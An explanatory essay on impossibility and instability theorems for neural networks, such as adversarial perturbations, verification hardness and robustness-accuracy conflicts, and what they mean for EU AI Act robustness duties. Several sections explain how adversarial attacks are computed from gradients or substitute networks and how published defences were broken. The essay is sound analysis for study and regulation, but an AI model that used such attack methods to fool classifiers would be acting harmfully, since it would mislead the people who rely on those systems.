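# Can mathematical proofs about the limits of AI inform regulation?

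## What a theorem about AI can say, and what a regulation needs

A limitation theorem is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, no system or algorithm of a given kind can have a given property. The most famous examples date from the 1930s, before AI. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Over the past decade or so, mathematicians have proved such theorems about machine learning, while governments have begun to require that AI systems be robust, accurate and safe. The Edinburgh mathematician Desmond Higham thinks the theorems and the requirements are heading for conflict. In *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) he discussed robustness and explainability, as British and European policy documents used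 the words, and wrote that there is "a well-defined sense in which such goals are mathematically unachievable". Whether a regulator should care about a theorem depends on exactly what was proved and what the rule requires.

### A classifier as a function

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the colour values of an image's pixels, and returns a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the answer. Image classifiers today are usually neural networks, in which the numbers pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed operation to the result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels that people gave to a large collection of examples. The network Squeezenet, for example, has 18 layers, chooses among 1,000 labels and was trained on more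 than a million photographs.

In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin took a photograph that the neural network Squeezenet correctly labelled as a peacock. Using an algorithm with access to the network's weights, they found a change to the photograph, invisible to the human eye, that made the network label it "scorpion". Any change to an input is called a perturbation, and one chosen to produce a wrong answer is an adversarial perturbation. The network's sensitivity to this one is an example of instability, meaning that a very small change in the input causes a large change in the output.

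Whether a change is "very small" depends on the norm, which is the mathematical term for a way of measuring size. An image of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel consists of 154,587 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Nobody will notice if every number shifts by 1, but changing a single number by 255 makes a visible dot. If the norm is the largest single change, the invisible shift has size 1 and the dot has size 255. If the norm is the total (Euclidean) length of the change, the dot still has size 255, but the invisible shift has size 393. A rule about "small changes" therefore has to name a norm, or it won't determine which of these two changes is smaller.

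Robustness is the property that the output stays correct under a stated set of input changes. A specification states exactly what the system must do. In the peacock example, it requires that for every image that differs from this photograph by at most 1 in each colour value, the highest score belongs to "peacock". Verification is a mathematical proof that the network meets the specification. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) defines the general problem as deciding, for a network $\phi$, a set $P$ of inputs and a set $Q$ of acceptable outputs, whether $\phi(P) \subseteq Q$, meaning that every input in $P$ leads to an output in $Q$. Testing checks only some members of $P$. In the peacock example, $P$ can hold as many as $3^{154{,}587}$ images, which is too many to test them all.

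A guarantee for one photograph is still not a guarantee for a product, which will meet photographs that nobody has taken yet. For that one also has to state where the inputs come from. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a paper on defining artificial general intelligence, puts this as a corollary: a robustness claim is incomplete if it leaves out either the set of allowed changes or the probability distribution of the inputs. (The theorem printed just above it has a slip, since its proof works only when the tolerated failure rate is zero. The corollary doesn't need the theorem.)

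### What limitation theorems assert

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts several dozen limitation results by the mechanism behind them: deduction, induction, indistinguishability, trade-offs and intractability. That helps people who want to prove new results. For someone writing a rule, sorting theorems by what they assert is more useful, because "impossibility" theorems can have quite different consequences.

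Some theorems, called inevitability results, show that for a typical input there is, with high probability, a small perturbation that flips the label. An attacker also needs a way to find that perturbation, and a separate group of theorems shows that it can be computed. Of the twelve results that Bastounis and colleagues tabulate in their survey, seven come with an algorithm for the attack. Random noise seldom triggers the instability, so a proof of existence alone may matter little for a rule about accidents, such as dust on a lens. Regulators who want to prevent sabotage should be concerned about the results that come with algorithms.

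Another kind of theorem shows that a good system exists but no algorithm can reliably find it. In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved that, for certain standard training problems, there are networks that come close to the best possible result, but no algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute them with probability better than one half. In such cases, a legal duty to do whatever is possible in principle would require something no developer can do in practice.

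A conflict theorem is a proof that two desirable properties exclude each other. Arrow's theorem about voting, for example, shows that no ranking method satisfies every condition on a short list of fairness conditions. In machine learning, Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that for one particular distribution of data, high accuracy in high dimension inevitably brings vulnerability to small perturbations. Each property is still possible on its own, so someone must choose how much of one to give up for the other. If the regulation is vague, the developer will make that choice alone.

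Finally, a system may be good without anyone being able to confirm it in reasonable time. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* shows that verification is already hard in this sense for networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output). *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves the same sort of hardness for networks with one input number and at most four neurons per layer, provided the number of layers can grow. Both results concern the worst case, so a particular network may well be easy to verify.

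Some claims that circulate as impossibility theorems have not been proved. In their table of such results, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark "unexplainability" as "not proved", along with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. They list "uncontrollability of AI" as proved, with the qualification "under degenerate conditions".

A theorem guarantees its conclusion only when its assumptions hold. As Higham points out, a designer who wants to escape an inevitability result must therefore make sure that at least one of its assumptions fails. Several of the results about perturbations, for instance, assume very high-dimensional data. Natural images may vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, and a designer can try to exploit that.

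### "For every" and "there exists"

The No-Free-Lunch theorem, a classical result, is roughly that for every learning algorithm there is a task on which it fails. This need not worry a company that sells a camera for reading number plates, because the task depends on the algorithm and there is no reason to think it is number plates. If the order were swapped, the theorem would be that there is a task on which every learning algorithm fails. If that task were reading number plates, the company could not make a working product, however clever its engineers were. The two statements use nearly the same words, and someone writing a press release could easily confuse them.

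In their main theorem, Bastounis and colleagues (2021) proved that for some tasks and data distributions, whatever network size is fixed, once there is enough data, every network of that size goes wrong very close to some of the data points. Yet a network of a different size is accurate and stable on the same data. If reading number plates were one of these tasks, the theorem would show that the company should not fix the size of its network before it knows how much data it has. It would not show that stable plate readers are impossible.

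The number of examples that counts as "enough data" grows as the 3/2 power of the product of the layer widths. For three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, that is about 32 trillion images, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Unless that constant is tiny, no plate reader will be trained on enough images to meet the condition. Real networks of ordinary size are also unstable, but the evidence for that is experimental. A lawyer who cited this theorem against a particular product would have to show that the theorem applies to it.

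### Theorems that rest on a conjecture

The assumptions so far concern data and networks, so one can at least try to check them against a product. A conditional result, however, holds only if some unproved mathematical statement is true, and inspecting the product can't show whether it is.

Nearly all claims that verification is too slow depend on unproven assumptions. Researchers have proved outright that verification is NP-hard (strictly, the "yes, it is safe" version is coNP-hard), so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. This rules out a fast method only if P is not equal to NP, and whether it is remains the best-known open question in computer science. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), on the blog *Computational Complexity*, that the field relies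 on assumptions because it lacks the tools to prove strong lower bounds outright. He considered some of these assumptions quite strong, including the strong exponential-time hypothesis and the unique games conjecture, and thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon.

Ten years later AI settled both within three weeks, proving one and refuting the other. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, as Fortnow reported in *Computational Complexity*'s *Open No More* (2026), so results that had depended on it became ordinary theorems. On 26 October the company released a refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, which also refuted the strong version. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a simple type. It held that the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT must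 grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refuted the hypothesis.

One of the theorems that lost its premise was about neural networks. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied the crudest way to verify a network, which is to list all the regions of input space on which it behaves linearly and check them one at a time. The number of regions grows very quickly as inputs and layers increase. They proved that, if the exponential-time hypothesis holds, no method does essentially better. The hypothesis was disproved 53 days after the latest version of their paper, dated 3 September 2026.

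Their bound may still be correct. Fortnow stresses in *Computational Complexity*'s *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the failure of the hypothesis leaves its consequences unsupported, not false. The NP-hardness results in the same paper as the bound do not depend on the hypothesis, so they still stand. Nothing changed for an engineer with a network to verify, either. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Computational Complexity*'s *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use.

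If a regulator had excused developers from verification because of the running-time bound, that reason would no longer hold, but verification would be just as difficult in practice. It seems wiser to base such an exemption on what current tools can do on current networks, and to revisit it as the tools improve.

### What makes a rule enforceable

A speed limit is a good example of a rule that works. It has a duty (do not drive too fast), a measurable quantity (kilometres per hour), a threshold (50), a test (a calibrated radar device), someone to run the test (the police) and a consequence (a fine). If any of these is missing, enforcement gets difficult. Without the quantity and the threshold, there is little left to enforce, because the driver and the police officer have no way to settle what "too fast" means.

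The requirement "the system shall be robust" does not specify what a system must do to comply. To apply it to an image classifier, someone has to specify the set of image changes it must withstand, the norm used to measure them, the source of the test images, the acceptable failure rate and who runs the test. Higham asks regulators for roughly this level of detail in defining terms such as robustness.

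Legislators seldom do this themselves. In product regulation, they usually write the duty into a statute and leave the numbers to a technical standard, which engineers can revise without a vote in parliament. The manufacturer, or an independent body authorised by the state, then checks the product against the standard before it goes on sale. After that, public authorities monitor products on the market and can order them withdrawn or impose fines.

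The EU's AI Act, which requires robustness in Article 15, takes this approach. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and the law presumes that systems conforming to it meet the Act's corresponding requirements. A manufacturer may ignore the standard but must then show compliance another way.

All but one of the European standards for high-risk AI were still in development in October 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated that month, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one that August. The delay was one reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that already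 have their own safety laws. The Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, reports that the Commission announced the first citation, of EN 18286, on 19 October 2026. That standard covers how a company organises its quality management.

The people who will turn "robust" into numbers therefore sit mostly on standards committees. Outsiders have trouble seeing what these committees do. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this with the Commission in late November 2026. A mathematician with a relevant theorem may do better to approach the committee than parliament. A theorem showing that robustness and accuracy conflict bears on the threshold, since a committee that sets robustness very high may unknowingly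 be setting accuracy low. A theorem about slow checking bears on the choice of test. An inevitability result bears on the statute itself, but only if the duty is absolute.

A theorem can show that no version of a product can meet a duty, if the theorem's assumptions fit the product. Legislators may then conclude that the duty is badly written or that nobody should sell the product, but the theorem doesn't show which conclusion is right. For scans, aircraft software, risk scores and chatbots, the hard question is when a proof is a reason to change the rule.

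## Why image classifiers can be fooled: the instability theorems

Mathematicians have several explanations for failures like Squeezenet's, which labelled a peacock "scorpion" after an invisible change to the photograph. The proposed causes are the way a classifier adds up its inputs, the shape of the data, the rare errors of very accurate classifiers, and the size of the network. The explanations rest on different assumptions, so a regulator can't treat them as one result.

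### Many small changes add up

Consider a classifier that chooses between two labels, A and B. It multiplies each input number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and answers A if the total is zero or more and B if it is negative. An attacker may change each of the $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$. To push the score down, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. All the changes then work in the same direction, and the score falls by

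$$\epsilon\,(|w_1|+|w_2|+\dots+|w_n|) = n\,\epsilon\,\bar{w},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average absolute weight. In their survey, Bastounis and colleagues take this argument from a 2015 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. The important part is the factor $n$: with enough inputs, even a tiny $\epsilon$ can produce a large shift.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If these are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store is 1/255. If every weight has size 0.01, the attacker can shift the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, by changing every value by this amount. If the weights are positive or negative at random, $b$ is zero and the colour values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a typical score is about 2.2 above or below zero, so this shift is enough to flip the classification of almost any photograph.

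Random changes do almost nothing to the same classifier. If a tester tosses a coin to decide whether to move each value up or down by 1/255, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift in the score is $\epsilon\sqrt{w_1^2+\dots+w_n^2}$, or about 0.015, which is smaller than the attacker's shift by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, here 388. The chance of shifting the score by even 1 this way is below one in $10^{900}$, so a laboratory could try a billion noisy versions of every photograph and find hardly anything wrong. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that purely random attacks aren't sufficient for stress-testing a system.

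Real networks are not linear, but smooth functions respond almost linearly to small changes. The gradient, which lists how sensitive the score is to each input, therefore plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. An attacker who has the network can compute the gradient quickly, with much the same procedure that developers use in training. An attacker who doesn't have it can estimate the gradient by feeding in slightly altered images, or can design a perturbation on a substitute network, since the same perturbation often works on several networks.

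The argument's weak spot is the average weight. If sensitivities shrank in proportion as $n$ grew, extra pixels would give the attacker no advantage. Anyone with access to a particular network can measure whether they do, without needing a theorem.

### Data close to a boundary

The linear argument needs no assumption about the data, whereas another group of results covers any classifier but only certain kinds of data. Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example in which data points are drawn at random from the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, the set of all points at distance 1 from the centre. Points whose first coordinate $x_1$ is positive (the northern hemisphere) belong to class A, and those with negative $x_1$ belong to class B.

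The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so the average of $x_1^2$ is $1/n$. Markov's inequality is the rule that a quantity which is never negative reaches $a$ or more with probability at most its average divided by $a$. Hence

$$P(x_1^2 \ge a) \le \frac{1}{na}, \qquad\text{and with } a = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}: \quad P\!\left(|x_1| \ge n^{-1/4}\right) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

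For $n$ = 150,528, these bounds are 0.051 and 0.26%. At least 99.7% of the points therefore lie within 0.051 of the equatorial plane, while two random points are typically about 1.4 apart. On an ordinary globe, only 5% of the surface is that close to the equatorial plane.

A very small move therefore takes almost any northern point into the south, where a perfect classifier must change its answer because the point now belongs to class B. The altered peacock image still shows a peacock, so changing the answer there is a mistake. The sphere argument shows that typical points lie close to a genuine boundary between classes, not that a machine makes mistakes. A rule that required the same output everywhere within 0.051 of a typical point would ban the correct classifier.

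Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved much more general theorems of this kind. They count an image as attackable if some point within distance $\epsilon$ gets a label other than the image's own class, whatever that nearby point really shows. For images with $n$ values between 0 and 1, take any classifier at all, and any class to which it assigns at most half of the possible images. A random image from that class is then either misclassified or attackable, in the Euclidean norm, with probability at least

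$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

$U$ is the peak density of the class. It equals 1 if the images of the class fill the whole space of possible images evenly, and it grows as they become more concentrated. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how fast a region grows when one adds every point within distance $\epsilon$ of it. In high dimension, a region that fills half the space grows to cover nearly all of it even when $\epsilon$ is small, so hardly any point is far from the region with a different label.

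How much this means for photographs depends on $U$. Shafahi and colleagues use $\epsilon$ = 10 in an illustration, which amounts to about 6.6 of the 255 steps in each colour value. At that size the guarantee works as long as $U$ stays below about $10^{274}$. If a class of images is restricted only to colour values in the upper half of the range, its density for 150,528 values is already $2^{150{,}528}$, or about $10^{45{,}313}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing. For this class, the bound becomes informative only when $\epsilon$ reaches about 129, a third of the greatest possible distance between two images. Photographs of peacocks are far more restricted, so the theorem probably guarantees nothing about small changes to them.

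The bound is also weak when a change is measured by the largest change to any single value, as in the linear example. If the attacker may alter each value by up to 8/255, the formula gives a lower bound of −4 on the probability, even with $U$ = 1. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A sharper version of their bound helps when a class fills only a small share of the space, as at least one of a thousand classes must. They also construct a class of images for which more pixels do not mean less robustness, and argue that the distribution of the data is the main cause of vulnerability.

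Later work has moved towards actual networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the geometric approach to convolutional networks, the type usually used for images, though the weights are random rather than trained. It also cites proofs by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues that certain trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples.

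### Rare errors that are close to everything

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a task that avoids the objection that the true label may have changed. The data lie on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. The attack moves a point only along its own sphere, so the true label never changes and every flipped answer is a real mistake.

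They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. Their attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors were too rare for random testing to find, but nearly every point had one nearby.

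Gilmer and colleagues also proved a theorem about any model on this task. If a model gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $n$ = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate has to fall to about 1 in 600,000. On this task, then, anyone who asks for substantially more robustness is asking for an error rate so low that ordinary testing can hardly measure it.

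Under the theorem, a network can avoid adversarial examples only by making no errors at all. A simpler network whose structure suited the task achieved this after training on 50 million points. The same type of network, trained on only a million points, made no errors in a test of 20 million but still had adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues also started a network from a perfect solution and continued training it. Its average loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce, improved, but within 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples. Because training optimizes average performance, an update can improve a product's average results while making its worst case worse.

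### When accuracy costs stability

Accuracy and robustness rise together for Gilmer's spheres but conflict for the data distribution that Tsipras and colleagues studied in 2019. According to the survey by Bastounis and colleagues, the Tsipras theorem covers any two-label classifier, measures the size of an attack by the largest change to any one input value, and includes a method for constructing the attack that is much like the one in the linear case.

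A made-up example shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose one input is either +1 or −1 and matches the true label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 inputs each lean towards the label by only 0.03, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging these weak inputs reduces the noise to 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each input by 0.06 can make the weak inputs lean towards the wrong label, and the same classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong input is still right 95% of the time under this attack, because a shift of 0.06 is too small to turn +1 into −1.

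No classifier in this setting can both beat 95% accuracy and resist attack, because beating 95% requires using the weak inputs, which the attacker controls. If nobody will ever attack the system, the classifier with 99.9% accuracy is better. The theorem doesn't show that photographs, or any other real data, have this structure.

A developer can build stability into a network's design. Bastounis and colleagues derive a limit on how strongly a network's output can react to small input changes by multiplying together the largest stretching factor of each layer's weights and the steepest slope of each layer's neurons. If every layer shrinks distances, the output can never move further than the input did. Cisse and colleagues proposed networks of this kind, called Parseval networks, in 2017. Such a constraint must reduce accuracy on some tasks, including ones like the made-up example. Stability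 also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a network that gives every photograph the same label is perfectly stable.

### Networks of a fixed size

The 2021 theorem of Bastounis and colleagues on networks of fixed size is the one that comes with the boldest legal claims: they suggest that current AI techniques may be illegal in certain key sectors. It doesn't depend on high dimension, since two input numbers are enough. There are classification tasks such that, for every norm and every perturbation size $\epsilon$, however small, one can find a probability distribution of data with the following property. Choose any number of layers and any number of neurons in each, and then draw enough training and test examples at random. With high probability:

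1. Some network of the chosen size labels every training and test example correctly.
2. Every network of the chosen size, however anyone trained it, makes a mistake within distance $\epsilon$ of at least $q$ of the examples. A single perturbation works for all $q$ of them and alters at most two input numbers.
3. A network of a different size labels every example correctly and keeps doing so within some distance of each one.

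The proof shows why the distribution depends on $\epsilon$. The first coordinate of each data point comes from a decreasing sequence such as 0.67, 0.40, 0.29, and the true label alternates between 0 and 1 along it. The correct rule is therefore a pattern of stripes that get narrower towards zero. The second coordinate is 0 for points with label 0 and a tiny number $\delta$ for points with label 1, so a very small network can score 100% using only the second coordinate.

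An attacker who subtracts $\delta$ removes this clue, and the proof sets $\delta$ small enough to stay within the attacker's limit. The network then has to tell the stripes apart by the first coordinate. The theorem concerns networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative and otherwise output the sum. Along a straight line, such a network's output is made of straight pieces, and the layer sizes limit how many. A network of fixed size must therefore get some stripes wrong once the data contain enough of them. A bigger network can tell the stripes apart without the clue.

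In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) give the example of someone learning the foreign word for "fire truck" from pictures in which every fire truck appears with a small horizontal blue line. The learner may conclude that the word means "blue line", and would then pass every test in which the fire trucks have the line but fail when it is removed. Thesing and colleagues conjecture that image classifiers in general learn "false structures" like this one, which are simple, accurate and unstable. They accept that no mathematical proof can establish this about trained networks, and compare the conjecture to a postulate in physics that gains support from experiments. Their evidence includes experiments in which a single, almost invisible perturbation changed more than 90% of a network's labels.

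How many examples are "enough" for the 2021 theorem? Add one to the number of neurons in each hidden layer and multiply the results together to get a number $M$. If the conclusion may fail with probability at most $p$, the training and test examples together must number at least

$$\frac{C}{p^3} \quad\text{and also at least}\quad C\,(qM)^{3/2}.$$

For two hidden layers of 100 neurons and $q$ = 1, $M$ is 101 × 101 = 10,201, and $M^{3/2}$ is about a million. For ten such layers, $M^{3/2}$ is about $10^{30}$. The proof requires the constant $C$ to be at least about 4 million, so the network with two hidden layers needs about 4 trillion examples and the one with ten needs about $5 \times 10^{36}$. Because of the $C/p^3$ term, even a network with a single hidden neuron needs 4 billion examples for the conclusion to hold with 90% probability, whereas Squeezenet had little more than a million.

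Test examples count towards the total, so the images a product processes in use could in principle make up the shortfall. But 4 trillion images would guarantee only that one of them is attackable.

An earlier version of the theorem, given by Thesing and colleagues, needs only 30,603 training examples for the two-layer network. But the proof uses examples placed by hand, not drawn at random. It also shows only that one of the best-fitting networks is unstable, which leaves open whether training could find a more stable one.

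The stable alternative in the third clause is less useful than it sounds. The theorem guarantees its stability only within a distance of $(Cm/p)^{-4}$, where $m$ is the number of training or test examples, whichever is larger. In the two-layer example, this distance is less than $10^{-75}$, whereas the smallest step in an image file is 1/255. The network that the proof constructs would have more than $10^{31}$ neurons, although a smaller one may exist. So the theorem doesn't show that the makers of Squeezenet overlooked a usable stable network. It does refute the hope that, for any task, one can fix the size of the network in advance and rely on more data and better training to make it stable. Better training here includes adversarial training, the common defence in which developers retrain a network on attacked examples.

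### Do the theorems apply to photographs?

The answer depends on the assumptions, which the survey by Bastounis and colleagues compares.

| Result | Data | Classifier | Norm | Algorithm for the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear argument | any | linear | largest single change | yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | not too concentrated | any | several | no |
| Gilmer and colleagues | two spheres | any | Euclidean | no |
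| Tsipras and colleagues | one specific distribution | any | largest single change | yes |
| Bastounis and colleagues (2021) | specific to the attack size | ReLU network of fixed size | any | yes |

No row in the table combines realistic photographs with a trained network of ordinary size. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge in the survey that a gap remains between the rigorous results and practical computation. They say the theory gives "a plausible high-level explanation" of the failures seen in experiments, and they expect its assumptions to become more realistic and easier to check. That seems fair, but it means the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorems. A regulator who wants to know whether a given classifier is fragile would learn more from one competent attack on it than from any theorem in the table.

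Another objection, from Higham, is that natural images may vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. This would weaken the sphere argument, which depends on a large number of dimensions. In 50 dimensions, Markov's inequality guarantees only that at least 86% of the points lie within 0.38 of the equatorial plane. Gilmer and colleagues' attack also found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions.

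But an attacker doesn't have to produce a natural image. The altered peacock can contain a faint pattern that no camera would record, and the linear argument depends on the full count of 150,528 inputs, regardless of where the data lie. Researchers have tried to remove such patterns before the image reaches the classifier, using two kinds of network that rebuild a cleaned-up image, but Shafahi and colleagues report that attackers broke both. Low intrinsic dimension is therefore a good reply to the geometric theorems, but it offers little protection against actual attacks.

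Human vision may be the best objection to applying these theorems to photographs. A theorem about every possible classifier also covers people, yet people still recognise the altered peacock, almost by definition, because they can't see the change. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) treats human vision, which is robust and has a low but nonzero error rate, as evidence against the view that no robust classifier exists. If people can withstand these changes to photographs, then photographs must violate the assumptions of any theorem that implies nobody could.

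This objection does not refute the 2021 theorem. Bastounis and colleagues stress that they study how deep learning fails even though another device, or a human, can be both accurate and stable. Human vision is one example, but a developer can't use it in place of a car's image classifier. For regulation, the objection does seem to settle that robustness to invisible changes is not mathematically impossible for photographs in general. Whether current methods can achieve it is a separate, practical question.

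### Measured reliability in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers have a poor record against deliberate attacks. Bastounis and colleagues write that experiments suggest the weakness is present in all convolutional networks and affects almost any image. Defences have often failed soon after publication. Shafahi and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues broke an entire set of defences from one 2018 conference. In 2024 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini broke a defence called SABRE by fixing one line of its code. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, written by a committee under Yoshua Bengio, however, found no clear winner between attack and defence.

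The leading systems of 2026 are multimodal models, which take both text and images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 of them answer easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four similar questions, which differ in names, order or layout but keep the same kind of task. It doesn't use adversarial perturbations. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a single try is correct and how often a model would get a whole family right in 16 tries, four for each question.

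| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16 tries, vision questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

Visual perception is the weakest skill. It accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning hardly reduced these errors. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on vision questions.

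These figures overstate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try. But people and models make different mistakes. Across all the candidate questions, people did best on vision, where the models did worst. Kelly and colleagues did not ask the same person the same question repeatedly, so the models' results over 16 tries can't be compared with people's.

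The pattern of a model's errors matters when designing a test. If GPT-6.2 Astra failed independently on 2.2% of its tries, it would get through 16 tries without an error only 70% of the time. It does so 92.4% of the time, because its mistakes recur on the same few questions. Different models also often fail on the same wording or picture. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, in 78 of 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced 11 failures. Testers therefore learn little from repeating a question to such a model and more from changing it slightly. Even that wouldn't have exposed the errors of Gilmer and colleagues' network, which answered 20 million new questions correctly and failed only when someone used its gradients to search for a mistake.

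## The EU AI Act's duty to be robust

Companies that sell AI systems in the EU for certain sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, will have a legal duty to guard against that kind of search. The duty is in Article 15 of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of these "high-risk" systems. Some mathematicians think no current system can comply. They are mostly right about the technology, but their argument depends on a reading of the word "resilient" that the rest of the Act doesn't support.

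### What Article 15 requires

Paragraph 1 of the final text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently for as long as it is in use. The Article gives no figure for an appropriate level. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage "the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", and paragraph 3 requires the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

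Paragraph 4 is about accidents. High-risk systems "shall be as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Permitted ways to achieve this include backup systems and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must also "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that the system's biased outputs distort what it learns next.

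The theorems about adversarial perturbations bear mainly on paragraph 5, which is about attacks. It requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change what the systems do "by exploiting system vulnerabilities". The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they include measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks", including adversarial examples. Machine-learning researchers would call protection against both accidents and attacks "robustness", but the Act classes protection against adversarial examples as cybersecurity.

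The recitals, the explanatory statements at the front of an EU law, aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 74 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) ties the appropriate level of robustness to the system's purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Recital 76 mentions adversarial attacks and calls for "a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks".

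### The argument that nobody can comply

Bastounis and colleagues suggested in 2021, before the Act existed, that current AI techniques may be illegal in certain key sectors. They relied on a January 2020 report from the Commission's research centre and on an April 2021 outline in which the Commission promised strict obligations, including a "high level of robustness, security and accuracy". The Act uses the word "appropriate" instead of "high".

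Higham made a similar claim about the finished Act in the University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* (2025). He argued that the Act has set an "impossibly high bar" if one takes the word "resilient" at face value. Bastounis and colleagues are more cautious in their survey, concluding that anyone who imposes "generically-worded, unquantified" rules on AI reliability must acknowledge that inevitability results exist.

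Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Current neural networks give wrong answers after small, deliberate changes to their inputs.
2. No current method of building them removes this weakness.
3. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against such changes.
4. A system is resilient only if such changes never succeed.

It would follow that no high-risk system built with current methods is legal.

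The evidence that networks are easy to fool and hard to fix is mostly experimental, and Higham himself describes the theory behind it as "emerging". The 2021 theorem on networks of fixed size also does not rule out a fix by another method. So the Act may require something that nobody can do yet, but this work does not show that it will always be impossible.

Legislators sometimes deliberately require what nobody can do yet. In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut several exhaust pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years, although no manufacturer knew how. Regulators and Congress later postponed the deadlines, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. A mathematician who says that current methods can't meet a legal duty has therefore not shown that the duty is a mistake.

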